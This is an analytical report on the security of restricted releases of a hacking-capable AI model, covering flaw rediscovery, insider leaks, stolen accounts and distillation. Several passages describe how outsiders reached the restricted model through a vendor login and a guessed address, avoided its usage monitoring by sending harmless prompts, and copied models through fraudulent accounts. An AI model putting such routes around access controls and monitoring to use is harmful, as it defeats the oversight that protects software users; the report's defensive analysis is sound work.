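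In *System Over Model, Tested*, the pseudonymous researcher clearbluejar showed how hard it can be to find an announced flaw without knowing which file contains it. The scanner, using a model small enough for a home computer, approved 30 findings across about 50 FreeBSD files. Only one was real, and it wasn't the announced flaw. An extra check on whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar ran the same model again on the right file, it found the flaw in all 17 attempts. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test built from flaws that AI tools had already discovered, also found that models could rediscover most of them when given the right file, but never all in a single run.

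Cheap models could therefore have flagged the FreeBSD flaw before April. The hard part would have been separating it from the false alarms, and an announcement that names a product or a type of flaw saves that work.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A hint harms defenders less if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. Researchers tried to measure how often this happens long before language models could find flaws. In 2017, RAND, an American research organization, estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the rate at 15% to 20%.

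The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different kinds of flaws. RAND studied about 200 exploits from a private collection. Collectors prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, and RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone made it public. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicates among flaws reported in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, which many people search at the same time. If rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, RAND's rate implies that outsiders would find about 1% of the flaws during Glasswing's 63 days, and Herr and colleagues' rate implies 3% to 4%.

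Both rates look too low for popular open-source software in 2026. The developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), reported that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrive daily. If at least one report a day is a duplicate, duplicates make up at least 10% to 20% of the total. That is about as high as the 2017 estimate for a whole year, but these duplicates arrive close together.

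In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Tom's Hardware attributes the duplication to researchers who run the same AI tools on the same code. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. Attempts to exploit the flaw began before the embargo ended.

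These reports don't establish a general rate. That would require counting how many flaws a second party finds within a fixed period, across many kinds of software. The kernel is one of the most closely searched programs in the world, so the rate for an obscure factory controller is probably much lower.

### What a hash hides

To claim credit for a finding before revealing it, a developer can publish a hash of the report now and the report itself after the fix. This is called a cryptographic commitment. Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224, a standard hash function that turns a document of any length into 56 characters. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to find another document with the same hash.

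The hash hides the report's contents and even its length. The main danger is that an attacker could guess a short, predictable document by hashing likely versions until one matched. A full technical report is too long to guess, and adding some random text removes the risk.

A hash proves only that someone had a certain file by a certain date. As Carlini and colleagues admit, the file could be empty. Until the developer publishes the file, nobody else can tell whether it describes a serious flaw or whether an AI model found that flaw.

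The text around a hash can reveal much more than the hash itself. Carlini and colleagues published a hash of an exploit for a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on the same computer. They didn't name the product, but they wrote that companies use it in production, that it is written in a language that normally prevents memory errors, and that the flaw is in an operation that bypasses this protection. Few products fit that description. If the language is Rust, programmers have to mark such operations with the word "unsafe", so an attacker can search the code for that word.

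A reader can also learn which product is vulnerable and what the attack achieves by comparing two parts of the same report. The main text identifies one hash as belonging to an unfixed flaw in FreeBSD, and the appendix lists the same hash under local privilege escalation, which means turning an ordinary user's access into full control.

In *System Over Model*, Fort followed Anthropic's practice and published a hash for a finding that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. But Fort also described the finding as a roughly 26-year-old memory error in the kernel's networking code. FreeBSD's public history shows which networking code has barely changed since around 2000, so an attacker could start there. Anthropic's later list of findings is safer, because a new entry contains only a date and a hash.

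### Imitation and coincidence

When a rival catches up after an announcement, the announcement may not be the reason. Imitation is well documented in a few cases. Fort and Vidoc Security both wrote that they chose their targets because Anthropic had showcased them, and Fort credits Anthropic for the idea of publishing a hash. But AISLE had been finding flaws with AI since mid-2025, so it already had the capability. According to AISLE, FreeBSD credited it and Anthropic with three security advisories each in the same release cycle, and some of AISLE's were for flaws that Anthropic hadn't reported.

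All of these imitators publish their work. Criminals and intelligence services would have good reason to hide theirs, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence of how many attackers adopted Anthropic's methods.

It is less clear whether the announcement influenced GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview reached its recipients. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic's own comparison, in which GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The announcement may have encouraged GLM 5.3's developers, but open models were already catching up quickly. Across twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found that open models typically match closed ones after about eight months. Stronger evidence of imitation would be a training plan that changed after 7 April, or signs that the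 developers had trained GLM 5.3 on answers from Mythos.

The duplicate kernel reports can't have resulted from the official announcement. Willison published Tarreau's remarks on 3 April, four days before the launch, and Tarreau dated the rise in reports to the beginning of the year.

### Reasons to announce

A public warning reaches defenders who will never get early access. Carlini and colleagues used their warning to urge everyone to install updates faster and to start using the models already on sale to search for flaws. A secret program could have paid the same early-access recipients to fix their software, but it would have left everyone else unprepared.

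Defenders did become much more active that spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of high and critical flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase must come from the extra money spent on searching, including Anthropic's usage credits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the announcement or the model.

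An announcement also lets outsiders check whether the restrictions are justified. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But according to Epoch AI, the model's scan of curl found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. However, AI scanners had already searched curl thoroughly.

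Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one recipients got.

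Epoch AI couldn't determine how large the advance in finding flaws was, because no suitable benchmark existed and discoveries rose at the same time as spending. Epoch AI suspects the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgment of how serious each flaw is.

According to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025, so rivals probably learned little from hearing that AI can find flaws. The leap in building exploits was bigger news, but Anthropic withheld the details of its most advanced work in that area, including the browser exploits. It could have made the same case for urgency without describing the unfixed flaw in the virtual machine monitor in so much detail.

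## Leaks by people inside recipient organizations

A developer has to trust its recipients' employees with much of what it leaves out of its announcements. By June 2026, about 200 organizations had access to Mythos-class models through Project Glasswing, and anyone at those organizations who could read the models' findings could leak them.

### What an insider can take

An employee who repairs software may see only reports of unfixed flaws in one product. A colleague who runs the model can usually also copy its exploits, the prompts and tools that make it work well, and the saved transcripts of each session.

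| What leaks | What an attacker gains | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an unfixed flaw | The flaw's location and often an input that triggers it | Until users install a fix |
| Working exploit | A ready-made attack | Until users install a fix |
| Prompts and tools | Better results from any model the attacker already has | Indefinitely |
| Transcripts | Findings, methods and a record of what failed | Findings until the fix, methods indefinitely |
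| Use of a login | The model itself | Until the developer closes the account |

The login is the most valuable of these, but an insider who lends it out risks detection because the developer can see every request. Copying a report from a shared folder leaves no trace that the developer can see.

Recipients' staff can't take the model's weights, because the weights never reach their computers. An employee's request goes as text to a data center, where the model runs, and text comes back. No request makes the server send the weights, and the employee's password doesn't open the storage that holds them. An insider could still try distillation, which means training another model on this one's outputs, but it would be hard to hide. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host the model, and some of their staff maintain the machines it runs on, so an insider there could in principle get closer to the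 weights.

### Microsoft's early warnings and the 2012 leak

Microsoft has shared details of secret flaws with selected defenders since 2008, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Its partners are security companies that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They use the details to write rules for antivirus programs and firewalls, which can block attacks while customers are still testing the patch. Partners get their first notice two weeks before each monthly release of patches, according to SC Media UK's *Microsoft SharePoint Compromise Pinned on Potential Leak*. MAPP shares details of flaws rather than a hacking tool, but otherwise it is the closest precedent for a defender-only release.

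On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, code that used the flaw to crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Its author could have worked out the flaw from the patch, but Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized part of the code.

Auriemma had sold a proof of concept in 2011 to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. Microsoft then used the proof of concept to build its own test program. The code on the Chinese website contained Auriemma's data packet and many lines of Microsoft's program, according to Redmond Magazine's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that the code also contained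 labels that Microsoft's response team uses. Someone working backward from a patch might write similar code, but it would not contain the same packet and internal labels.

Microsoft's security director, Wee, confirmed in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that details in the public code appeared to match what MAPP partners had received. In May, Wee named the Chinese security company Hangzhou DPTech as the source in *MAPP Update* (2012) and said Microsoft had removed it from the program for breaching its agreement. Wee did not say who at the company had passed the code on, or why. It's unclear whether attackers had the code before it became public.

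Because the patch was already out, the public leak hurt only people who had not installed it. Auriemma pointed out that a patch shows where a flaw is but not always how to trigger it, and that a proof of concept shows how. A leaked proof of concept helped attackers more in 2012 than it would now, because language models can often produce one from a patch in minutes. A leak during the two weeks before a patch would do much more harm, because defenders would have nothing to install.

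### The suspected Exchange and SharePoint leaks

Microsoft investigated a possible leak by a partner in 2021. On 23 February, it had given some partners proof-of-concept code for flaws in Exchange, its email server. A broad wave of attacks seems to have begun on 28 February, before Microsoft released the patches on 2 March. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled the code given to partners, though this is much weaker evidence of a leak than an identical packet would be. Other hackers had been using the flaws since January, so the exploit could have spread from them. Microsoft did not announce whether it had found a leak.

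The suspicion about SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, rests mostly on timing. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* gives the dates of the notices to MAPP partners. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the dates of the attacks, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) covers the emergency update.

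| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher breaks into SharePoint at a hacking contest |
| 24 June | MAPP partners get their first notice |
| 3 July | Partners get a second notice |
| 7 July | Partners get a third notice, and the first known attempts to use the flaws occur |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches that turn out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | One group starts installing ransomware through the flaws |
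| 19 July | Microsoft publicly warns of the attacks |
| 20 July | Microsoft issues an emergency update |
| 22 July | Microsoft blames three China-based groups |

Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft confirmed on 22 July that its original fix for the SharePoint flaw had not worked, according to Pearson's *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* (2025). The 7 July date for the first attempts is fairly reliable, because the security company Check Point also gave that date, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*.

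Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that someone had leaked the details. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* relays an interview in which he gives two reasons: the attacks began the day before the patch came out, and the exploit got past that patch. The second reason is weak because, according to Microsoft, the attempts on 7 July targeted the original flaws, so attackers could have worked out the bypass later by studying the incomplete patch.

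Alternatively, Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable suggested that the attackers might have used a language model, since a researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini model. But if that researcher worked from the patch or a public description, that example doesn't explain attacks on the day before the patch.

The contest is a better alternative explanation. Its organizers announced in May that the winning attack combined a way around SharePoint's login with an unsafe way of loading data, so anyone could learn the product and the types of flaw. Suppose an attacker worked out the rest from that and was equally likely to strike on any day in the seven and a half weeks between the contest and the patch. There would be about a one in four chance that the attack came after the first MAPP notice. Compared with this alternative, the timing raises the odds of a MAPP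 leak by a factor of about four. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a leak. Besides the MAPP partners, Childs's own organization was another outsider that knew the details, because it had run the contest.

Satter reports that Microsoft investigated its partners but in August declined to say how far the investigation had got. China's government denied involvement in the attacks.

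Microsoft had already changed the program by then. Since July 2025, it has limited what it shares with partners in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). This includes China, where about a dozen partners were based. Partners in these countries no longer get proof-of-concept code. They have also lost their head start, because the more general written description they get instead arrives at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

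The restriction makes sense even if no partner leaked anything. A company can't promise to keep a flaw secret if the law requires it to tell its government, and its employees may pass on details of the flaw without meaning harm. Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies as MAPP partners, and the program still occasionally shares proof-of-concept tools.

### Employees who took exploits and secrets

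Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Over three years from 2022, he stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He reportedly made $1.3 million, according to Lawfare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that the broker also paid him for support after the sale and that his employer lost $35 million.

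According to TechCrunch's account of the court filings, Williams had full access to the company's secure network, including its activity logs, which helps explain why he wasn't caught sooner. He carried the files out on an external drive. In October 2024, more than two years after the thefts began, the company learned that one of its products had reached an outside broker and put Williams in charge of the investigation. He confessed to the FBI in August 2025 and pleaded guilty that October. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, an FBI official blamed greed. The U.S. Treasury also sanctioned the broker, according to CyberScoop.

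HackerOne runs a service through which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, so its staff can read many reports before anyone has fixed the flaws. One employee had access from 4 April to 23 June 2022. The Stack reports that the employee anonymously contacted seven customers outside the HackerOne platform and asked to be paid for flaws that other people had found.

A suspicious customer alerted HackerOne on 22 June, 79 days after the employee's access began. HackerOne's logs recorded who had opened the reports and when, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne Employee Caught Stealing Vulnerability Reports for Personal Gains* (2022). The company identified the employee within a day. It cut off their access and locked their laptop, then traced payments to a false account. It dismissed the employee a week after the investigation began and found no sign that anyone had used the flaws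 in an attack, according to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022).

The employee could pass the reports off as independent discoveries because duplicates are common on such services. The customer still noticed something odd, but such a scheme would be harder to notice now that AI tools have made genuine duplicates more common.

CrowdStrike, a security company that later became one of Glasswing's launch partners, fired an employee in October 2025 for sharing pictures of his computer screen. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a criminal group, published the pictures in November. They showed internal dashboards and a login panel, and the group claimed to have paid $25,000 for the employee's help, according to OODA Loop's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*. The group also claimed to have received authentication cookies,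 according to Red Hot Cyber's *CrowdStrike Insider Fired for Providing Sensitive Data to Criminal Hackers* (2025). These small files keep a browser logged in, and anyone who copies a valid one may be able to get in without a password.

CrowdStrike denied that the group had got into its systems and said its customers stayed protected throughout (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). It referred the case to law enforcement but has not disclosed how long the employee was leaking before it noticed.

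The Vault 7 leak was much larger. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the CIA, abused his administrator privileges and sent the agency's hacking tools and documents to WikiLeaks in 2016, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years* (2024). WikiLeaks published the first of 26 batches on 7 March 2017. MCAC's *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks sentenced to 40 years* reports that prosecutors thought Schulte wanted revenge for how the CIA had responded to his earlier security breaches. He received a 40-year sentence in 2024, which also covers possession of child sexual abuse images.

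The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year later. The agency's own review, part of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, concluded that the CIA might never have noticed if a foreign government had taken the files and kept quiet. Unlike Schulte, who wanted people to see the files, a spy would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Which controls would have helped

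Limiting each person's access to what their work requires would have helped most at the CIA. According to the agency's review, staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. Compartments would have left Schulte with less to take, though they would not have stopped him from leaking. HackerOne could have restricted its employee to a few customers' reports. Limiting access would have done little at CrowdStrike if the employee needed the dashboards for work.

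Williams's leak is a harder kind to prevent because he was the general manager. But a general manager doesn't need to be able to copy exploits to a portable drive on his own. If every copy had required two people's approval, he would have needed an accomplice or a convincing excuse.

Anthropic's caps on users per organization apply this idea to the model, but they don't limit how many people can read the findings once someone has put them in the organization's bug tracker. The background checks Anthropic requires would probably not have caught Williams or Schulte. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and Schulte was a CIA officer, so both had presumably passed much stricter checks.

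Investigators used logs to solve the HackerOne case within a day, but only after a customer had complained. Logs help only if someone other than the thief reviews them. An AI developer has an advantage over Trenchant and the CIA because it keeps its own record of how recipients use the model, which a recipient's administrator can't alter. If an account suddenly starts requesting exploits for products the recipient doesn't make or use, the developer can ask why.

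However, Anthropic stores this traffic for only 30 days by default. An investigation like HackerOne's that began on day 79 would have no records from the first seven weeks. Recipients therefore need their own logs, kept for longer and controlled by someone outside the team that uses the model. They also need to record who opens a report after it leaves the model, although logging can't detect someone photographing a screen.

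HackerOne took 79 days to catch its insider, longer than Glasswing's 63-day window, and the CIA and Trenchant took much longer. The known unauthorized use of Mythos Preview involved a contractor's access. A lack of known leaks by employees would be weak evidence that there are none, because an insider who began copying reports when Glasswing launched would have been doing so for only eight months by early December 2026.

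Keeping exploits separate from findings would have prevented the DPTech leak as it happened, because Microsoft would have sent only a description of the traffic that firewalls should block, with no packet to publish. Separating them would have been less practical at HackerOne, because the people who assess a report usually need the proof of concept to check it. Trenchant sold exploits, so it had to keep them, but it could have stored the parts of an attack in different places, each with its own small group of users.

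AI models reduce the value of this separation because an attacker who steals a description of a flaw can ask a model to write the missing exploit. In Anthropic's N-day study, public models rarely managed to do this, so separation would have given defenders some time in 2026. It will give them less as public models improve.

Contracts mainly deter companies. DPTech lost its early warnings after the leak, which must have hurt a company that sells protection against new attacks, and other partners could see what they would lose by leaking. But the contract didn't prevent the leak, and a threat to the company's membership means little to an employee offered $25,000 by a criminal. Glasswing's confidentiality agreements have the same weakness. They also can't override a law that requires a recipient to report flaws to its government.

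Employees who leak can be prosecuted, but none of these cases shows that prosecution prevents leaks. Williams kept selling even though stealing government hacking secrets is known to bring long sentences in some cases, probably because he didn't expect to be caught. Prosecution also requires a suspect within reach of the courts. The sanctions on the Russian broker may do more to deter the next insider, because an exploit is worth less to a thief who can't easily find a buyer or spend the money.

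## Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An outsider needs only a working login to use a restricted model, not help from a disloyal employee. People often lose control of their logins without meaning to.

### How access reaches someone else

When an employee logs in, the service gives the browser a temporary session token, like the cookies in the CrowdStrike case. Programs that call a model directly use an API key, a string of characters that may stay valid for months. Either one looks the same to the service no matter who sends it.

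Thieves collect passwords through fake login pages, or from a breach at another website where an employee used the same password. Malicious software on a laptop can copy session tokens. Programmers sometimes leave API keys in code they publish. An organization may also give a login to a contractor, whose computers it doesn't control. Some people sell their logins. Others share them with colleagues to save time, and the logs then show which account made a request but not which person.

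### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported on 21 April 2026 that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details developers have left exposed.

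The group needed a login and the model's online address. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one person had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed the address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had revealed that format.

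Guessing the address shouldn't have been enough to gain access. A service should check both that a login is valid and that its holder may use the particular model. If Bloomberg's account is right, the second check was missing or too permissive somewhere. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that outsiders had exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors, whereas The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions only the contractor's credentials. Anthropic didn't name the vendor, so it's hard to tell which version is correct.

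Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. It didn't confirm how the group got in, when, or how many people were involved.

The other details come from Bloomberg's unnamed source, who seems to have been the contractor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model. The source said the group was curious rather than malicious. To avoid detection, the source said, it had entered no prompts related to hacking and had instead tried tasks such as building simple websites.

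A demonstration can't prove what the group didn't do, and the source had an obvious reason to play down the harm. Still, the claim is plausible, because people quietly building exploits would have had little reason to contact a reporter. The source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models has less support, and Hackread notes that there is no confirmed evidence for it.

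Anthropic should be able to check all of this against its own records, but it doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the investigation or the date it cut the group off. Its statement refers to a report of unauthorized access, which suggests it learned of the problem from the press. By then the group had been using the model for 14 days, or 22% of the 63-day window. Mythos Preview can turn patches into exploits within hours, so a hostile group would have had plenty of time.

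David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access at the recipient companies. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. His first point is reasonable, although this leak came through a contractor that evaluated models, not one of those companies. His second doesn't follow, because the group relied on one member's login and a foreign government would have needed its own way in. But monitoring that missed hobbyists for two weeks might well have missed professionals too.

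### Mozilla's bug tracker

A thief who gets into the system where an organization keeps its findings doesn't need the model. In September 2015, Mozilla announced that an attacker had broken into a privileged account on Bugzilla, where it tracks flaws in Firefox. Most of Bugzilla is public, but Mozilla restricts reports of serious unfixed flaws to trusted people. One of them had used the same password on another website, and a breach there exposed it.

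The attacker viewed about 185 private reports. Of these, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to security, 22 concerned minor security problems, and 53 described severe flaws. Mozilla had already shipped fixes for 43 of the severe flaws when the attacker read the reports, which left ten that the attacker could use against fully updated browsers.

| Time from the attacker's first view to the fix | Severe unfixed flaws |
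|---|---|
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

Mozilla believed that the attacker used one of the ten flaws, from the middle group. In early August 2015, an advertisement on a Russian news site exploited a flaw involving Firefox's built-in PDF viewer. The attack searched visitors' computers for saved settings from programs that developers use and, on Linux, for keys for logging in to other machines, then uploaded what it found to a server. One stolen password had therefore helped someone steal many more credentials. Mozilla released a fix on 6 August, the day after a user reported the attack.

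Mozilla traced the unauthorized access back to at least September 2014 and saw signs that it might have begun a year earlier. One unfixed flaw was enough for an attack. The same kind of account would probably have been more useful to an attacker in the spring of 2026, when Mozilla was fixing hundreds of flaws found with Mythos Preview. Reports of serious flaws are normally kept private until users have the fix.

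Afterward, Mozilla made everyone with access to sensitive reports change their password and use a second login step. It also reduced the number of privileged users and limited what each could do. The second login step would probably have stopped this attacker, and narrower privileges would have made the break-in less useful.

### The market in AI accounts

Some thieves sell access instead of using it. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach language models, apparently to resell the access at the account owner's expense. Sysdig estimated that the bill could exceed $46,000 a day. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group that had collected Microsoft customers' exposed credentials and resold access to the company's AI services, along with instructions for producing harmful content.

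A bill of that size would alert most owners. A Glasswing recipient that was spending free usage credits might notice more slowly.

Resellers also do a large trade in access to accounts they open under false pretenses. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so resellers charge customers to send requests through these accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It spread its traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, and it replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

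Fraudsters most often got their accounts through programs for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. A program for security researchers has the same problem as a defender-only release, because people who attack software for a living can describe their work much as defenders do.

Access to a restricted model should be harder to resell in bulk, because Anthropic caps the number of approved users per organization in its upper tiers. A seller whose account is closed can't quickly open another, because they would first need another approved user or organization.

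### Copying a model through its answers

With enough accounts, a rival can also distill a model. It collects the model's answers and trains its own model to be more likely to give the same answers to the same questions. After enough examples, the rival's model answers new questions of the same kind in a similar way.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, both of which matter for hacking. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

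OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

A larger campaign followed during Glasswing's 63 days. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of this kind on the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

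That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over the 45 days. An ordinary programmer could easily send as many, so no single account had to look suspicious. Anthropic had attributed the February campaigns to specific developers by comparing network addresses, account details and timing across many accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic had caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training.

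Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read it, because it argues that such campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune that export controls don't cover the copying itself (unauthorized distillation).

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival learned. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total, but a small number of well-chosen examples can be valuable. In 2025, DeepSeek made several smaller open models much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. Its alleged exchanges with Claude would equal nearly a fifth of that number. But in some of those exchanges Claude only graded other answers, so they weren't examples for a model to imitate.

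This kind of copying captures only part of the original model. According to UC Today's *Anthropic Seeks US Action Over Alibaba’s Alleged AI Distillation Campaign*, the alleged Alibaba campaign collected responses, not weights, source code or the original training data. The copy learns only from the kinds of questions someone asked, so it doesn't pick up the original's other abilities. An answer may also leave out the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, but that explanation may not match how Claude reached the answer.

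Long tasks are harder to copy than short ones because small mistakes add up, and successful examples don't show how to recover from them. Suppose a model trained on such examples takes each step of an attack correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from an error. It will complete a 20-step attack 82% of the time, but a 200-step attack only 13% of the time.

A rival can close much of this gap by having its model practice. Anthropic says some campaigns collected tasks as well as answers, so that a model could attempt the tasks and learn from the results. This method suits exploit building because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The copied answers only need to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally, and it can then improve without the original model.

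The fraudulent accounts probably reached only Claude models on general sale, since Anthropic didn't sell Mythos Preview openly. A rival couldn't learn from the copied answers how to do what only Mythos Preview could do, but the answers may still have made its model better at programming in general, which would help it find flaws. Anthropic's letter presents distillation as a way for China to reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. That is believable, but the size of the campaign isn't enough to estimate how much sooner.

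A stolen Glasswing login would be more useful for this purpose. To collect 150,000 exchanges in 63 days, a thief would have to send about 2,400 requests a day. That volume might not stand out, because a recipient that runs many copies of the model on a large program can legitimately send thousands of requests. An investigator would have to look at the content of the requests as well as their number.

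### What account controls catch

Some controls keep a thief out, while others limit how long an intruder can stay.

| Control | What it catches | How quickly | What a thief keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A false person or organization | Before access begins | Nothing |
| Hardware key | Someone who has only the password | At login | Nothing |
| Limit to known networks | A login, token or key used from elsewhere | At the first request | Nothing |
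| Usage monitoring | Unusual requests, volumes or groups of accounts | Seconds to weeks | Everything obtained before the alarm |
| Revocation | Nothing by itself, since someone must first suspect the account | Usually within hours of the decision | Everything obtained before the cutoff |

Identity checks work against resellers who invent customers, but they can't show who uses an account after it is approved. The contractor in the Mythos case had a real job and real permission to use some of Anthropic's models. Even a thorough check may omit a fact that later matters, such as nationality under the US government's June order.

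A hardware key is a small device that proves the user has it in hand. The website sends a random number, and the device signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The signature also covers the website's address, so the real site will reject a signature made for a fake login page. A hardware key would have stopped the attacker who had the Bugzilla password.

A hardware key doesn't stop someone who copies the session token after the login. If tokens last 12 hours, a thief who copies one at a random moment has six hours on average, which can be enough to build an exploit. Some services tie the token to a secret stored in the employee's computer, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. A hardware key also doesn't stop an employee from logging in and letting someone else use the computer. API keys need separate protection because programs use them with no person present.

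With a network limit, the service accepts requests only from the organization's own network, so a token copied to a criminal's computer won't work. The refused request also alerts the organization that someone has a credential they shouldn't have. But an intruder working inside a vendor's system can send requests from a network the service accepts. Anthropic described the Mythos incident as access through a vendor environment, so a network limit might not have helped there. These limits are also harder to maintain when staff work from home, unless they connect through the office network first.

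Monitoring is the main defense against an intruder who has got past the login. Automated systems can check each request as it arrives. Anthropic also has tools that look for coordination among many accounts, but these take longer because the pattern has to build up. The Discord group avoided attention by asking for websites. An intruder in a recipient's account could hide more easily, since requests for exploits are part of the recipient's ordinary work.

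Monitoring also conflicts with secrecy, because many companies don't want an AI developer to store their private code or details of their unfixed flaws. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Storing less data leaves less for a thief to steal, but investigators may then depend on the customer's own logs to learn what an intruder asked for.

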